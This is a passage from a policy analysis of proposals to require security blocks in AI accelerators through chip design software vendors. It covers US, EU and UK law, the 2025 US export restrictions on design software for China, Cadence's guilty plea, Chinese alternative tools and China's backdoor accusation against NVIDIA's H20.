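A duty on chip design software and IP vendors would need to apply inside the United States. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon are American, and a licence that Synopsys sells to NVIDIA in California is not an export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat one kind of domestic transfer as an export, the sharing of source code or controlled know-how with foreign nationals, but that rule is too narrow to support the duty.

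BIS may be able to impose the requirement on American designers at tape-out. Sending technical data abroad is an export, so a designer that sends its layout to TSMC in Taiwan is exporting technology. BIS could in principle allow this only for designs that include an approved security block. The condition would bind the designer, not the toolmaker, and it would not cover chips made at TSMC's factory in Arizona.

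Congress could go further, because it can regulate products sold within the country. Two older laws could serve as models. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to make their networks capable of lawful wiretaps, and requires their equipment suppliers to provide the necessary features at a reasonable charge. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the sale of analog video recorders that do not respond to a particular copy-protection signal. The 1994 act is the closer model because it puts the main duty on carriers and a supporting duty on their suppliers.

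A vendor might object that the government cannot force it to write code. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the government dropped the case before a court ruled on the argument.

Siemens would be easier to bind than its German ownership suggests. Its EDA business was formerly an American company, Mentor Graphics of Oregon, and BIS contacted it too in May 2025. American-origin software stays under the EAR wherever it is. German ownership did not protect Bosch, which agreed to pay BIS $36.2 million over unlicensed exports to Huawei and its affiliates, according to Diaz Trade Law's *Bosch Agrees To Pay $36 Million Penalty To BIS For Unauthorized Shipments* (2026).

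Arm is a harder case. Congress could regulate what Arm licenses to American customers, since Arm does business in the United States. If engineers in Cambridge designed a core and Arm licensed it to a Korean company, US rules would cover the core only through the foreign direct product rule or if American content exceeded a set share of its value, generally 25%. Arm also does design work in Austin, Texas, so coverage might differ from one core to the next. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had concluded neither Washington nor London would grant an export license for its fastest server cores to be sold to the Chinese company Alibaba. That is good evidence that export rules can stop Arm from selling a core, but little evidence that either government could require Arm to add a circuit to one.

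### German, British and EU law

Germany and the United Kingdom belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on sensitive technology. The 2022 control on gate-all-around design software came from a decision by that group, so its members are expected to restrict the same tools. Germany does this mainly through the EU's regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses, and the United Kingdom through its own export lists. Like 3D006, these rules restrict sales but do not specify what a customer's chip must contain.

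From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require hardware and software sold in the EU to have a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorized access, and security updates. Manufacturers will also have to take care that components from other companies, which could include licensed cores, do not weaken their products' security. EDA software sold in the EU will itself have to be secure, but the act does not make vendors responsible for the security of chips that customers design with it.

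A security block could increase a chip designer's obligations under the act. Processors and custom chips "with security-related functionalities" belong to a category of important products with stricter assessment rules. An accelerator might enter that category because of the block, though regulators may find that existing accelerators already belong there. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give European authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and this would include flaws in a block that the United States had required.

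British product security rules, in force since April 2024, ban default passwords on consumer devices and require makers to state how long they will provide security updates, but they do not cover data-center accelerators. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers more leverage over Arm because it covers deals involving processor designs and the management of roots of trust. Ministers could attach conditions if someone bought a large enough stake in Arm, but they could not use the act to make Arm include a security block in the designs it ordinarily licenses.

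No known German, British or EU law requires an accelerator to prove its location to a government or to stop without a licence.

### Binding the toolmaker or the chip seller

Supporters of a duty on toolmakers can point out that three EDA firms serve nearly every chip designer, including start-ups that do not yet sell anything. The duty would apply before a chip exists, and it would cover accelerators that a company designs for its own data centers and never sells. Chip sellers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money on a chip even if a smuggler buys it. EDA firms mostly earn the same fee wherever the chip goes, although IP vendors that collect royalties, as Arm does and Synopsys wants to, also earn more when more chips are sold.

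Four American designers supply nearly all AI computing power, and Congress can bind them directly. A law for the three toolmakers, one of them German-owned, would cover only one fewer company and would hardly be simpler to administer. It would also still depend on the same four designers to connect the block properly.

Chip sellers also have the access and control that a working scheme needs. They see the whole design, sign the certificates that make a device key trustworthy, update the firmware and know the first buyer. A toolmaker normally does none of this. If a smuggled accelerator were found with its security block disconnected, a court would have to decide whether Synopsys was responsible for a change its customer made. To limit that risk, vendors would probably add disclaimers and ask to inspect designs, which customers would resist.

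Timing is also a reason to bind the chip seller. Location checks can run on software and existing keys, so Commerce could require them within the year that the June text allows. A circuit inserted by design tools would take years to reach most frontier AI work. This delay matters less for usage licences or metering, which may need new hardware whichever company the law binds.

A toolmaker rule would add the most coverage where the designer is outside the United States and its chips stay in its own country. If a Korean company designs an accelerator with American software, has Samsung make it and sells it to a Korean data center, export controls on the chip mostly do not apply, but a condition on the software licence would still reach the designer. Such companies are a small part of the market today. A government that wanted to cover them could combine a general duty on chip designers with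 a duty on vendors, like the one in wiretap law, to supply a tested security block.

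## The 2025 US restrictions on design software for China and their reversal

BIS has used its power over the EDA vendors against an entire country once, in 2025, when it required a licence for most sales of chip design software to China. It dropped the requirement after 40 days, during trade negotiations. BIS did not ask the vendors to change what went into chips, but the episode is the best evidence available of how quickly they obey an order, what it costs them and how their customers react.

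### The letters of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer within a country any software classified as 3D991 or technology classified as 3E991 if a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere else. Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives these terms. BIS said such shipments carried an "unacceptable risk" of military use, according to an earlier Cadence filing reprinted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* (2025). Siemens said it was also notified on May 23, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). Until then, most Chinese companies outside the military and the Entity List could buy this software without a licence. Kirkland & Ellis calls BIS's use of these letters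 novel, because BIS had traditionally named particular buyers.

The restriction applied to licensed cores as well as software. In its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), which concerns older sales, BIS gave the export classification 3E991 to cores that Cadence had sold to a Chinese customer. Arm is not known to have received a letter, so Chinese designers could apparently still license its cores on the same terms.

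For several days it was unclear which companies BIS had contacted. On May 28 the Chinese outlets IC Smart and MyDrivers reported that Siemens had to stop all EDA support in mainland China, and Reuters and the Financial Times reported similar notices to Cadence and Synopsys. TrendForce's *US Rumored to Order EDA Giants to Halt Support in China* (2025) collected these reports and the companies' denials. A Cadence executive told reporters that support for Chinese clients had not changed, although BIS had sent the company a letter five days earlier. Synopsys published its quarterly results the same day, and its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told analysts that it had received no notice. He said the full-year forecast already accounted for current export rules and a decline in China.

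Ghazi's statement was out of date within a day, because Synopsys received its letter on May 29. For the previous six days, the company had apparently been allowed to sell products in China that Cadence could not. Synopsys (2025) then withdrew the forecast it had published on May 28. Its shares fell more than 10% in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

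### What stopped and what kept working

The vendors could still apply for licences, and press reports said BIS would review each application separately. Synopsys nevertheless suspended all sales, shipments and new orders in China, telling its staff there in a memo described by Reuters that the new rules "broadly prohibit" selling its products and services in the country. Siemens blocked Chinese access to its technical websites, according to IC Smart. Cadence called the requirements complex and asked BIS for clarification. BIS is not known to have approved any sale before it withdrew the letters.

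Chinese designers kept the tools they had already installed. Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters did not affect software running on customers' own premises but prohibited updates, patches and other services. Engineers could therefore continue to simulate, synthesize and lay out chips until their company's licence keys expired. If those keys last three years and expire evenly over that time, about 4% would have expired during the 40 days the ban lasted (40 ÷ 1,095), compared with a third in a year. A longer ban would therefore have done much more damage.

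Losing support would have hurt teams close to tape-out sooner, because they may need a bug fix or help with a failed check at short notice. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr, cited by TrendForce, estimated that over 90% of chip designers use Siemens's Calibre for sign-off. Designers could still run the version they had, but a company starting a project on a new manufacturing process was worse off because it might need a newer release. There is no public count of how many Chinese projects were delayed or stopped.

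American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, but the talks did not immediately change the software restrictions. On July 2 BIS rescinded the letters to all three vendors with immediate effect. Cadence and Synopsys (2025) said they were restoring access for affected customers. A Siemens spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily on July 3 that the company had already restored full access and resumed sales and support (*BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025). None of the three reported a new condition in return, such as an extra check on Chinese customers. Cadence warned investors that some customers might have found replacements in the meantime and that BIS might impose new licence requirements.

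### The revenue at stake

Synopsys took in $989.5 million from China in its 2024 financial year, about 16% of its total revenue, and Cadence took in $550 million, or 12%, according to TrendForce. A simple estimate of the revenue exposed assumes that sales arrive evenly through the year:

exposed revenue = yearly revenue from China × days restricted ÷ 365

Siemens publishes no comparable figure, so the table applies the other two firms' percentages to the $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion that Kundojjala and colleagues estimate for Siemens EDA.

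| Vendor | Yearly revenue from China ($ million) | Days restricted | Revenue exposed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | 989.5 | 34 | 92 |
| Cadence | 550 | 40 | 60 |
| Siemens EDA | 264 to 400 (assumed) | 40 | 29 to 44 |
| Total | | | 181 to 196 |

The total is just under 4% of the industry's $5.09 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Industry revenue still grew by 8.6% from a year earlier, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.1 Billion in Revenue* (2025).

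Cadence lost less than the estimate suggests. China's share of its revenue fell from 11% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to the figures that accompany Cadence's *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025). Total revenue was about $1,242 million and then $1,275 million, so sales to China fell by about $22 million, from $137 million to $115 million. Cadence rounds the percentages, so the true drop could be anywhere from $9 million to $34 million, but even $34 million is little more than half of the $60 million exposed.

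The gap has several possible explanations. Customers may have bought more than usual before May 23. Some licence revenue may have continued to count while customers used software they already had, although an analyst on Cadence's *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) said the company had been unable to book one month of Chinese revenue, and its finance chief, John Wall, did not dispute this. The published terms also did not name 3B991, the BIS category for machines that imitate a chip before it is made, so sales of those machines may have continued. Cadence had a record quarter for this hardware but did not say how much of it went to China.

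Cadence raised its forecast for the year. John Wall, its chief financial officer, had expected Chinese revenue to be flat in 2025, but in July he said it would probably grow a little. He also said that strength in other regions had more than offset the effect of the restrictions.

Synopsys did worse, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to BIS. It reported revenue of $1.74 billion for May to July, below the $1.76 billion to $1.79 billion it had forecast before the letter. That revenue included about two weeks of sales from the newly acquired Ansys, which the forecast probably left out, so the underlying shortfall was probably larger. At the $2.9 billion a year that Synopsys (2025) later forecast for Ansys, two weeks of sales would be worth about $110 million, which would put revenue about $145 million below the midpoint of the forecast. A Morgan Stanley analyst independently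 estimated that the cores business alone had fallen about $120 million short of expectations.

On the company's earnings call, Ghazi gave three reasons for the shortfall (Synopsys, 2025). The restrictions had disrupted the start of new designs in China, a major foundry customer had run into trouble, and Synopsys had made poor decisions about which cores to develop. He called the first two the primary causes but did not say how much of the shortfall each caused. Revenue from cores fell 8% from a year earlier to $428 million, while revenue from design automation, which includes Ansys, rose 23%.

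SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025) puts more weight on the restrictions than Synopsys did. In the quarter before the letter, the company's Chinese revenue was already down 29% from a year earlier, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* (2025). Finance chief Shelagh Glaser told analysts that it rose from the previous quarter during the restricted one.

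Ghazi said the restrictions changed customers' behavior for longer than the 34 days they lasted, because customers doubted whether to sign multi-year contracts. He described their worry as "If they start an investment in a chip, can they finish it?" A postponed three-year contract can cost a vendor far more than 34 days of sales. Investors also expected Chinese customers to look for other suppliers, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* reported that shares in Chinese design software firms jumped.

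Synopsys still had record revenue of $7.054 billion for the financial year, with help from Ansys. Synopsys (2026) reported that its cores business had returned to year-over-year growth by the quarter that ended in July 2026, though the comparison with the weak quarter of 2025 made growth easier.

### Security measure or bargaining chip

BIS's stated ground for the restrictions and earlier US policies support reading them as a security measure. The United States had controlled design software for gate-all-around chips since 2022 and had put Empyrean, a leading Chinese EDA company, on the Entity List in December 2024. A rule for all of China also has a practical advantage over a list of banned buyers, since a banned buyer can order under another name. Cadence admitted in July 2025 that this had happened with its products before the restrictions. If every Chinese sale needed a licence, officials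 could examine each buyer before the vendor shipped anything.

Others saw the letters as a way to pressure Beijing. Trivium China, a firm that analyzes Chinese policy, describes the ban in *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) as a response to China's slow approval of rare-earth exports. Washington believed the delays violated the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. In late June both governments confirmed a further deal. According to Jacobs's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*, China would speed up approvals for rare-earth minerals, which many US industries need, and the United States would remove some of its restrictions. BIS withdrew the letters about a week later, and the Commerce Department had not publicly explained why when Jacobs wrote.

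BIS's treatment of a company outside the chip industry supports the second reading. Enterprise Products Partners, an oil and gas pipeline operator, received a similar letter about sales to China, and BIS withdrew it on the same day as the software letters. The military risk of the pipeline company's exports is much harder to see than that of chip design software.

The lifting of the restrictions is also hard to explain on security grounds. BIS had found an unacceptable risk in May, and nothing is known to have reduced it by July. BIS reminded Enterprise Products that its other rules still applied, including those on banned buyers and military uses. But those rules had also applied in May, when BIS judged them insufficient.

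Bargaining therefore explains the withdrawal better than security does. The evidence about why BIS chose design software is weaker, because nobody has published the government's internal discussions. The two motives are also compatible, since Chinese chip designers' heavy dependence on American tools makes the software both a security concern and useful in a negotiation.

### Cadence's guilty plea

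On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after BIS lifted the restrictions, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The case concerned sales to the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. The United States had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear weapons work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under the alias Central South CAD Center.

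BIS counted 56 sales and loans to this customer between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million:

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | 22.0 |
| Hardware and related software, on loan | 22 | 9.9 |
| Cores | 7 | 10.8 |
| Software, sold | 17 | 2.6 |

Some of the subsidiary's staff deliberately hid the buyer's identity. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive." The address in the customer database did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. The subsidiary's staff also earned commissions for meeting sales quotas. Managers outside the subsidiary had clues to the buyer's identity too. In 2017 a vice president told a senior colleague that the customer designed chips for the maker of the world's second-fastest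 supercomputer, and the colleague replied that they should sign it up.

Lawyers at Cadence's headquarters stopped the sales in September 2020 after a change in the rules on military buyers led them to examine customers more closely. Cadence then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with some of the same staff, and transferred software and cores to it until February 2021.

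BIS also charged Cadence over downloads by three companies on the Entity List: Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron. Gaps in Cadence's systems let them download software at various times between 2016 and 2021. But Cadence had stopped sending them licence keys, so they could not unlock most of what they downloaded.

The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was $95 million. Because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the company owed about $141 million in total, roughly three times the value of the sales to the university. The plea agreement still needed a judge's approval when prosecutors announced it. BIS also required two internal audits of Cadence's export compliance. The first covers the year starting in September 2025, with a report due by March 1, 2027, and the second covers the following year.

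The case shows that the military risk BIS cited in May was real, and some of the products were in the two categories the letters covered. It also shows that BIS and prosecutors could act against a specific buyer without restricting sales to every company in China, although this took years.

### The October 2025 threat and the position in late 2026

China tightened its rare-earth export controls again in October 2025. On October 10, President Trump responded that the United States would impose export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1, along with an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The Commerce Department published no definition of critical software, so it is unclear whether the controls would have included EDA, though EDA was an obvious candidate after the May restrictions.

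Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30. China agreed to suspend the new rare-earth controls for a year, the United States dropped the extra tariff, and no software controls took effect on November 1. This time Trump himself had publicly linked software to rare earths, which also strengthens the bargaining interpretation of the earlier episode.

As of early December 2026, BIS is not known to have reimposed the May 2025 licence requirement by rule or letter. BIS does not have to publish its letters, but Synopsys and Cadence both disclosed theirs in 2025 and would probably disclose another that threatened a similar share of their revenue. Synopsys also raised its full-year forecast in August 2026, which would be surprising if it had just lost access to the Chinese market. Exporters still need a licence to supply American design software to Chinese companies on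 the Entity List, and the separate control on design software for gate-all-around transistors remains.

### Lessons for a security-block mandate

The letters show that BIS can stop all three vendors' sales to a country within about a week, including those of German-owned Siemens. But a vendor can comply with a ban by stopping sales, whereas a security-block mandate would require it to develop and support a circuit. The vendors' speed in May 2025 is therefore little evidence of how quickly they could deliver a block.

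Synopsys also stopped all sales in China when BIS had asked for licence applications, which suggests that vendors may halt sales when a rule is unclear. If BIS made licences conditional on a loosely defined "root of trust", a cautious vendor might suspend foreign sales until it knew which circuits qualified. BIS would need to publish a specification first and give all three vendors the same start date. The six-day gap between the letters to Cadence and Synopsys made little practical difference, because nobody changes design tools in six days. A gap of several months would let customers start their next projects with a vendor the rule did not yet cover.

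The episode's duration matters most for a mandate, because forty days is a small fraction of the time a designer would need to add a security block to a new accelerator. If the government might trade away a requirement within weeks, designers would have a good reason to wait before redesigning their chips. The government can withdraw a letter as quickly as it can send one. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, though a president could still weaken it if it allowed waivers.

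The revenue figures are only a partial guide to the effects of a mandate. They measure the effect of blocked sales, whereas under a mandate vendors could still sell to any customer that accepted the security block. Losses would depend on how many customers refused, which the 2025 figures don't measure. The vendors also absorbed the restrictions easily because China provided at most 16% of their revenue. Requiring the block for all foreign customers would put much more revenue at risk.

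According to Ghazi, Chinese companies hesitated to start designing chips because Washington might cut off their tools before they finished. A usage licence would raise the same worry about finished chips, while a location check alone would worry buyers less.

Installed software would weaken a mandate as it weakened the ban, because customers could keep using versions without the block until their license keys expired. The Cadence case suggests that withholding keys works, because Huawei and SMIC got past the company's download controls but mostly could not use the software without keys.

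The Cadence case weakens the argument that toolmakers should bear the duty because they have less reason than chip sellers to overlook a smuggler. Cadence's sales staff had quotas to meet and disguised a military customer for more than five years. A vendor's staff might be just as reluctant to report a large customer that had disconnected its security block. BIS fined Cadence and ordered audits, and it could do the same under a mandate. But such audits examine the vendor's own sales and shipping records, which would not show whether a customer's chip contained a working block.

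## How designers, buyers and governments could avoid or resist the requirement

Chinese chip designers have the strongest reason to avoid an American security block, and the 2025 restrictions gave them a reason to replace Western design software too. They can already swap some licensed cores for RISC-V or in-house designs. Replacing the software is harder, because a designer needs a working tool at every step from RTL to sign-off.

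### Chinese design tools in 2026

Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and Ansys together had 82.5% of the Chinese market for chip design software in 2024, according to 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities. Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, had 5.9%, the American firm Keysight 3.3% and all other vendors 8.3%. Chinese firms together had between 5.9% and 14.2%, depending on how much of that 8.3% was theirs. They may have gained little since 2020. TrendForce (2025) puts China's self-sufficiency in design software above 10% for 2024 and calls this a notable improvement, but it has also relayed a figure of 11.5% for 2020.

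Chinese firms have probably gained more business since then. Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, and Kundojjala and colleagues write that local firms won customers designing chips for older manufacturing processes. Synopsys's management said that "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives."

Newer processes are more difficult. 吴 and 胡 reproduce estimates of how many kinds of tool have a mature Chinese version, and which processes those versions support:

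| Kind of tool | Coverage by mature Chinese products | Processes supported |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, memory, radio and display circuits | 100% | 14 nm in general, 7 or 5 nm for some tools |
| Digital circuits | 80% | 14 nm in general, 7 nm for some tools |
| Chip manufacturing | 70% | Not given |
| Packaging | 60% | Not given |

The estimates come from an article by Liu Weiping and colleagues. Empyrean's chairman has the same name, so the industry may be assessing its own tools. Even by these estimates, Chinese digital tools, the kind an AI accelerator mostly needs, are well behind the 5-nanometer-class process NVIDIA used for the H100.

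Empyrean's purchases indicate which digital tools it lacks. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) lists verification, place-and-route and logic optimization. Empyrean plans to pay about $32.9 million for control of Easy-Logic, which specializes in logic optimization (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*). It also bought about 7.8% of S2C, which makes emulation hardware, through an investment partnership, according to TrendForce.

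Univista, a Shanghai firm founded by former Synopsys and Cadence staff, is strongest in testing. According to trade press reports relayed by TrendForce, it is the only Chinese vendor that covers both the full verification of digital designs and the insertion of test circuits. A security block could be inserted into a chip in much the same way as test circuits, so the Chinese government could ask a domestic supplier if it wanted its own block in Chinese accelerators.

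Some other announcements are less relevant than they sound. Qiyunfang, a firm linked to Huawei, launched two design programs in October 2025, but they are for circuit diagrams and printed circuit boards and do not lay out chips, as PCB Directory's *SiCarrier and Huawei Introduce New Proprietary EDA Software for Chip Manufacturing* (2025) makes clear. DIGITIMES (2025) relays the firm's claim that more than 20,000 engineers use its products. SEIDA, a start-up led by a former Siemens EDA employee, promised software for correcting mask patterns by early 2024 but had no public result by mid-2026, according to Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*.

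### Huawei's complete tool chain

Huawei has gone furthest toward working without Western chip design tools. The Star's *Huawei's software heralds breakthrough* (2023) reported that Huawei said it had developed tools with Chinese partners for chips above 14 nanometers and would finish verifying them that year. In 2026 it turned to "logic folding", which stacks a chip's logic in vertical layers to shorten the wires between circuits. Huawei hopes this will match the density of much newer processes without the most advanced lithography machines. The method needs software that arranges all the layers together.

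On September 1, 2026, a Huawei executive presented a list of the Chinese tools used to design the company's first logic-folding chip. The list covers every step from planning to sign-off and includes Univista's simulator, according to 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026). In November the head of Phlexing, which supplies programs for checking signals and power, said Huawei had linked its software with other Chinese tools and tested the chain on a real chip project. He called it the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). IT之家's *华为与行芯科技打造“韬 EDA”，实现行业首次国产 EDA 工具串链成功* (2026) adds that several foundries and packaging companies took part.

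These are suppliers' accounts, and they omit the manufacturing process, the chip's size and any comparison with Western tools. Huawei labeled its list version 0.1. In May, He Tingbo, president of its chip business, said the tools it had developed in-house over six years were still far from mature, according to HK01's *華為韜定律引發國際關注* (2026). HK01's *華為韜定律｜EDA工具是最大瓶頸* cites industry insiders who regard design software as the main bottleneck for logic folding.

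Outside assessments in mid-2026 were also cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* (2026) judged that no Chinese company offered a full digital flow that could compete at advanced processes. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (2026) expected progress to be difficult, and Digital Today's *China's EDA industry joins Huawei's Tau Scaling 3D chip push* estimated that commercialization was four to five years away. All three appeared before Huawei published its list, so they may understate how complete the chain now is. They are still a fair guide to its quality, because nobody has published a result that contradicts them.

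Chinese tools would weaken a mandate most inside China, where a designer could use them with a Chinese foundry and avoid every check. A new default would not have affected Huawei anyway, which supplied 2.9% of the AI computing power in the shipment figures used earlier. The American designers that supply the rest have little reason to switch to the slower Chinese tools. Even if they did, TSMC would still require a clean result from Siemens's Calibre.

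A designer in a third country is a harder case. The title of one of Li's articles suggests that Korean firms could get cheaper tools from Empyrean. A Korean designer that did most of its work in Empyrean's software but manufactured at Samsung would still need Calibre, so a check at sign-off would catch more of these designs than a block inserted at synthesis. Beijing could prevent even that check on its own companies' designs by keeping the layouts from foreign foundries. The Straits Times' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* cites a Financial Times report that officials had considered restricting the overseas production of advanced chips based on Chinese designs.

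### Unlicensed copies and open-source tools

A designer could also keep using Western software without a valid licence. In 2021 Cadence sued Syntronic, a Swedish engineering company, alleging that its Chinese subsidiary used unlicensed copies. The next year a California judge ordered Syntronic to bring 24 computers from China for inspection. Vendors can seldom obtain such an order against a company with no business in the United States.

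Someone who can disable a program's licence check can probably disable a check for the security block too. But an unlicensed user gets no support, and designing for the newest manufacturing processes requires recent releases that work with the foundry's design kit. A foundry that required a vendor's signature on the layout would also reject the design. Unlicensed copies would therefore mainly help designers whose foundry does not check for a signature and whose manufacturing process is supported by older versions of the software.

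Designers who use unofficial copies of chip design software also risk getting a version that someone has tampered with. In 2015 attackers spread XcodeGhost, a modified version of Apple's app-writing software, through Chinese file-sharing sites. It added malicious code to apps, including a version of WeChat, without their developers' knowledge.

Designers could avoid commercial licences altogether by using open-source tools. OpenROAD, which began in 2018 with DARPA funding and a team led by the University of California, San Diego, turns RTL into a finished layout without human help. Designers have used it for hundreds of small chips, and the smallest process with well-documented working chips is 130 nanometers. It can also lay out designs for a 12-nanometer process at GlobalFoundries, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has published tests of working chips made that way. Researchers often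 demonstrate it on ASAP7, a design kit for an imaginary 7-nanometer process.

China has a comparable project, iEDA, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) present as an open infrastructure for design software. Its contributors include Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a 2023 paper, the iEDA team reported three tape-outs, at 110 and 28 nanometers, with 700,000 to 1.5 million gates each. At four transistors per gate, the largest has about 6 million transistors, and AMD's MI455X has more than 50,000 times as many.

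Anyone who wants a competitive accelerator today therefore cannot avoid a mandate by using open tools. They would be more useful to an auditor, who could use them to build a small security block from its published code without trusting any vendor's program.

### Whether AI systems are closing the gap

AI could narrow the gap by operating existing tools better, writing new ones, or writing the RTL that a designer would otherwise license. Nearly all the public evidence from 2026 is about AI operating existing tools.

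Empyrean's chairman said in September that AI agents had cut a design and simulation task from four weeks to one, according to Dir.bg's *Китай вкара ИИ агенти в проектирането на чипове*. If that task took up a fifth of a project, the whole project would finish only 15% sooner. The company later released a family of agents for its products, and 聯合新聞網's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* (2026) relays the company's results. In the most concrete result, for an open-source processor, an agent generated more than 200 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which synthesis builds a chip. Of these, 118 helped, and the processor's top speed rose from 1.81 to 1.83 gigahertz.

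That is a gain of about 1%, on a test that Empyrean chose itself. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens also released agents during 2026, so faster work at Empyrean does not mean it is catching up. Empyrean's agents use its conventional sign-off programs to check their output, so if those programs are inaccurate at a new process, the agents will optimize toward the wrong target. Vendors improve accuracy by comparing the programs' predictions with measurements of finished chips, which they get from foundries. Chinese vendors can get these measurements from Chinese foundries but have little access to TSMC's newest processes.

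*RTL-CLAW* (Yu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an open-source system from Tongji University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong in which AI agents run the design flow. The system connects to open-source and commercial tools through plug-ins, so it too still needs those tools.

There is no public evidence that an AI system has written a synthesis or place-and-route program that matches the commercial ones. This could change quickly, because AI has made writing software much cheaper and the three Western vendors' advantage lies partly in decades of accumulated code. AI-written RTL may reduce reliance on vendors sooner, since a designer that can generate and test its own memory controller has less need to license one, although the controller's analog circuits would be harder to replace. If a mandate needs several years to reach most chips, policymakers should not assume that the commercial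 tools will keep their lead.

### China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20

Buyers can also refuse a chip because they think someone else controls it. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to meet US export limits. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let sales resume after banning them in April.

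The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had called NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months before, and although the bill had not passed, it was enough to cast suspicion on a chip already on sale.

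NVIDIA immediately denied the claim. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a control built into the hardware would give attackers a single point to exploit. He also rejected the comparison with phone features for remote locating and erasing, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

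Bloomberg reported that month that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. NVIDIA then reportedly asked suppliers to stop work on the chip. Its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The company attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told Chinese technology firms to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

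Fear of a back door only partly explains China's refusal of American chips. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese accelerators, and the April ban had already shown those companies that Washington could stop supplies at any time. Much of the refusal also came from the government rather than the buyers. The dispute is good evidence that a rival state will cite a security block as a reason to reject American chips, but weak evidence about what a private company in Malaysia or France would do if its government had no objection.

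In an earlier case, buyers were free to refuse the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two US government agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key, so that police could listen with legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the part that made the keys recoverable, and the government dropped the plan after few customers bought the devices.

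If Chinese buyers refused chips with the required security blocks, sellers would lose revenue, but this would do little to defeat the mandate, since one of its aims is to keep advanced chips from Chinese users. It would matter more if buyers in third countries refused, because they might turn to Huawei, although for now its chips would be slower and scarcer. NVIDIA's decision in November 2026 to require its monitoring software at foreign neoclouds will be a useful test of whether such buyers refuse. It also weakens Reber's distinction, because those customers can no longer choose whether to run the software.

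Supporters of a mandate can respond by leaving out the shutdown function, since a block that can only answer a location check cannot be used to stop the chip. Where a usage licence is necessary, several parties could hold parts of the signing key. If any t of n parties can approve a licence, blocking it takes n − t + 1 refusals. With five parties and a threshold of three, three would have to refuse to stop a chip, so no single government could do it alone.

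Shared control would help buyers only if the parties were independent. Clipper split its keys between two US government agencies, which did little to reassure foreign customers. Splitting a key by technical means does not settle who should hold the parts. Including China among the parties might satisfy Chinese buyers, but Washington would be unlikely to accept it, and a group of American allies would not reassure Beijing.

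### Distrust of the design tools

Designers have another reason to object if their design software adds a circuit they did not request, because the circuit looks to them like a back door. Research on compromised tools shows why that suspicion is reasonable.

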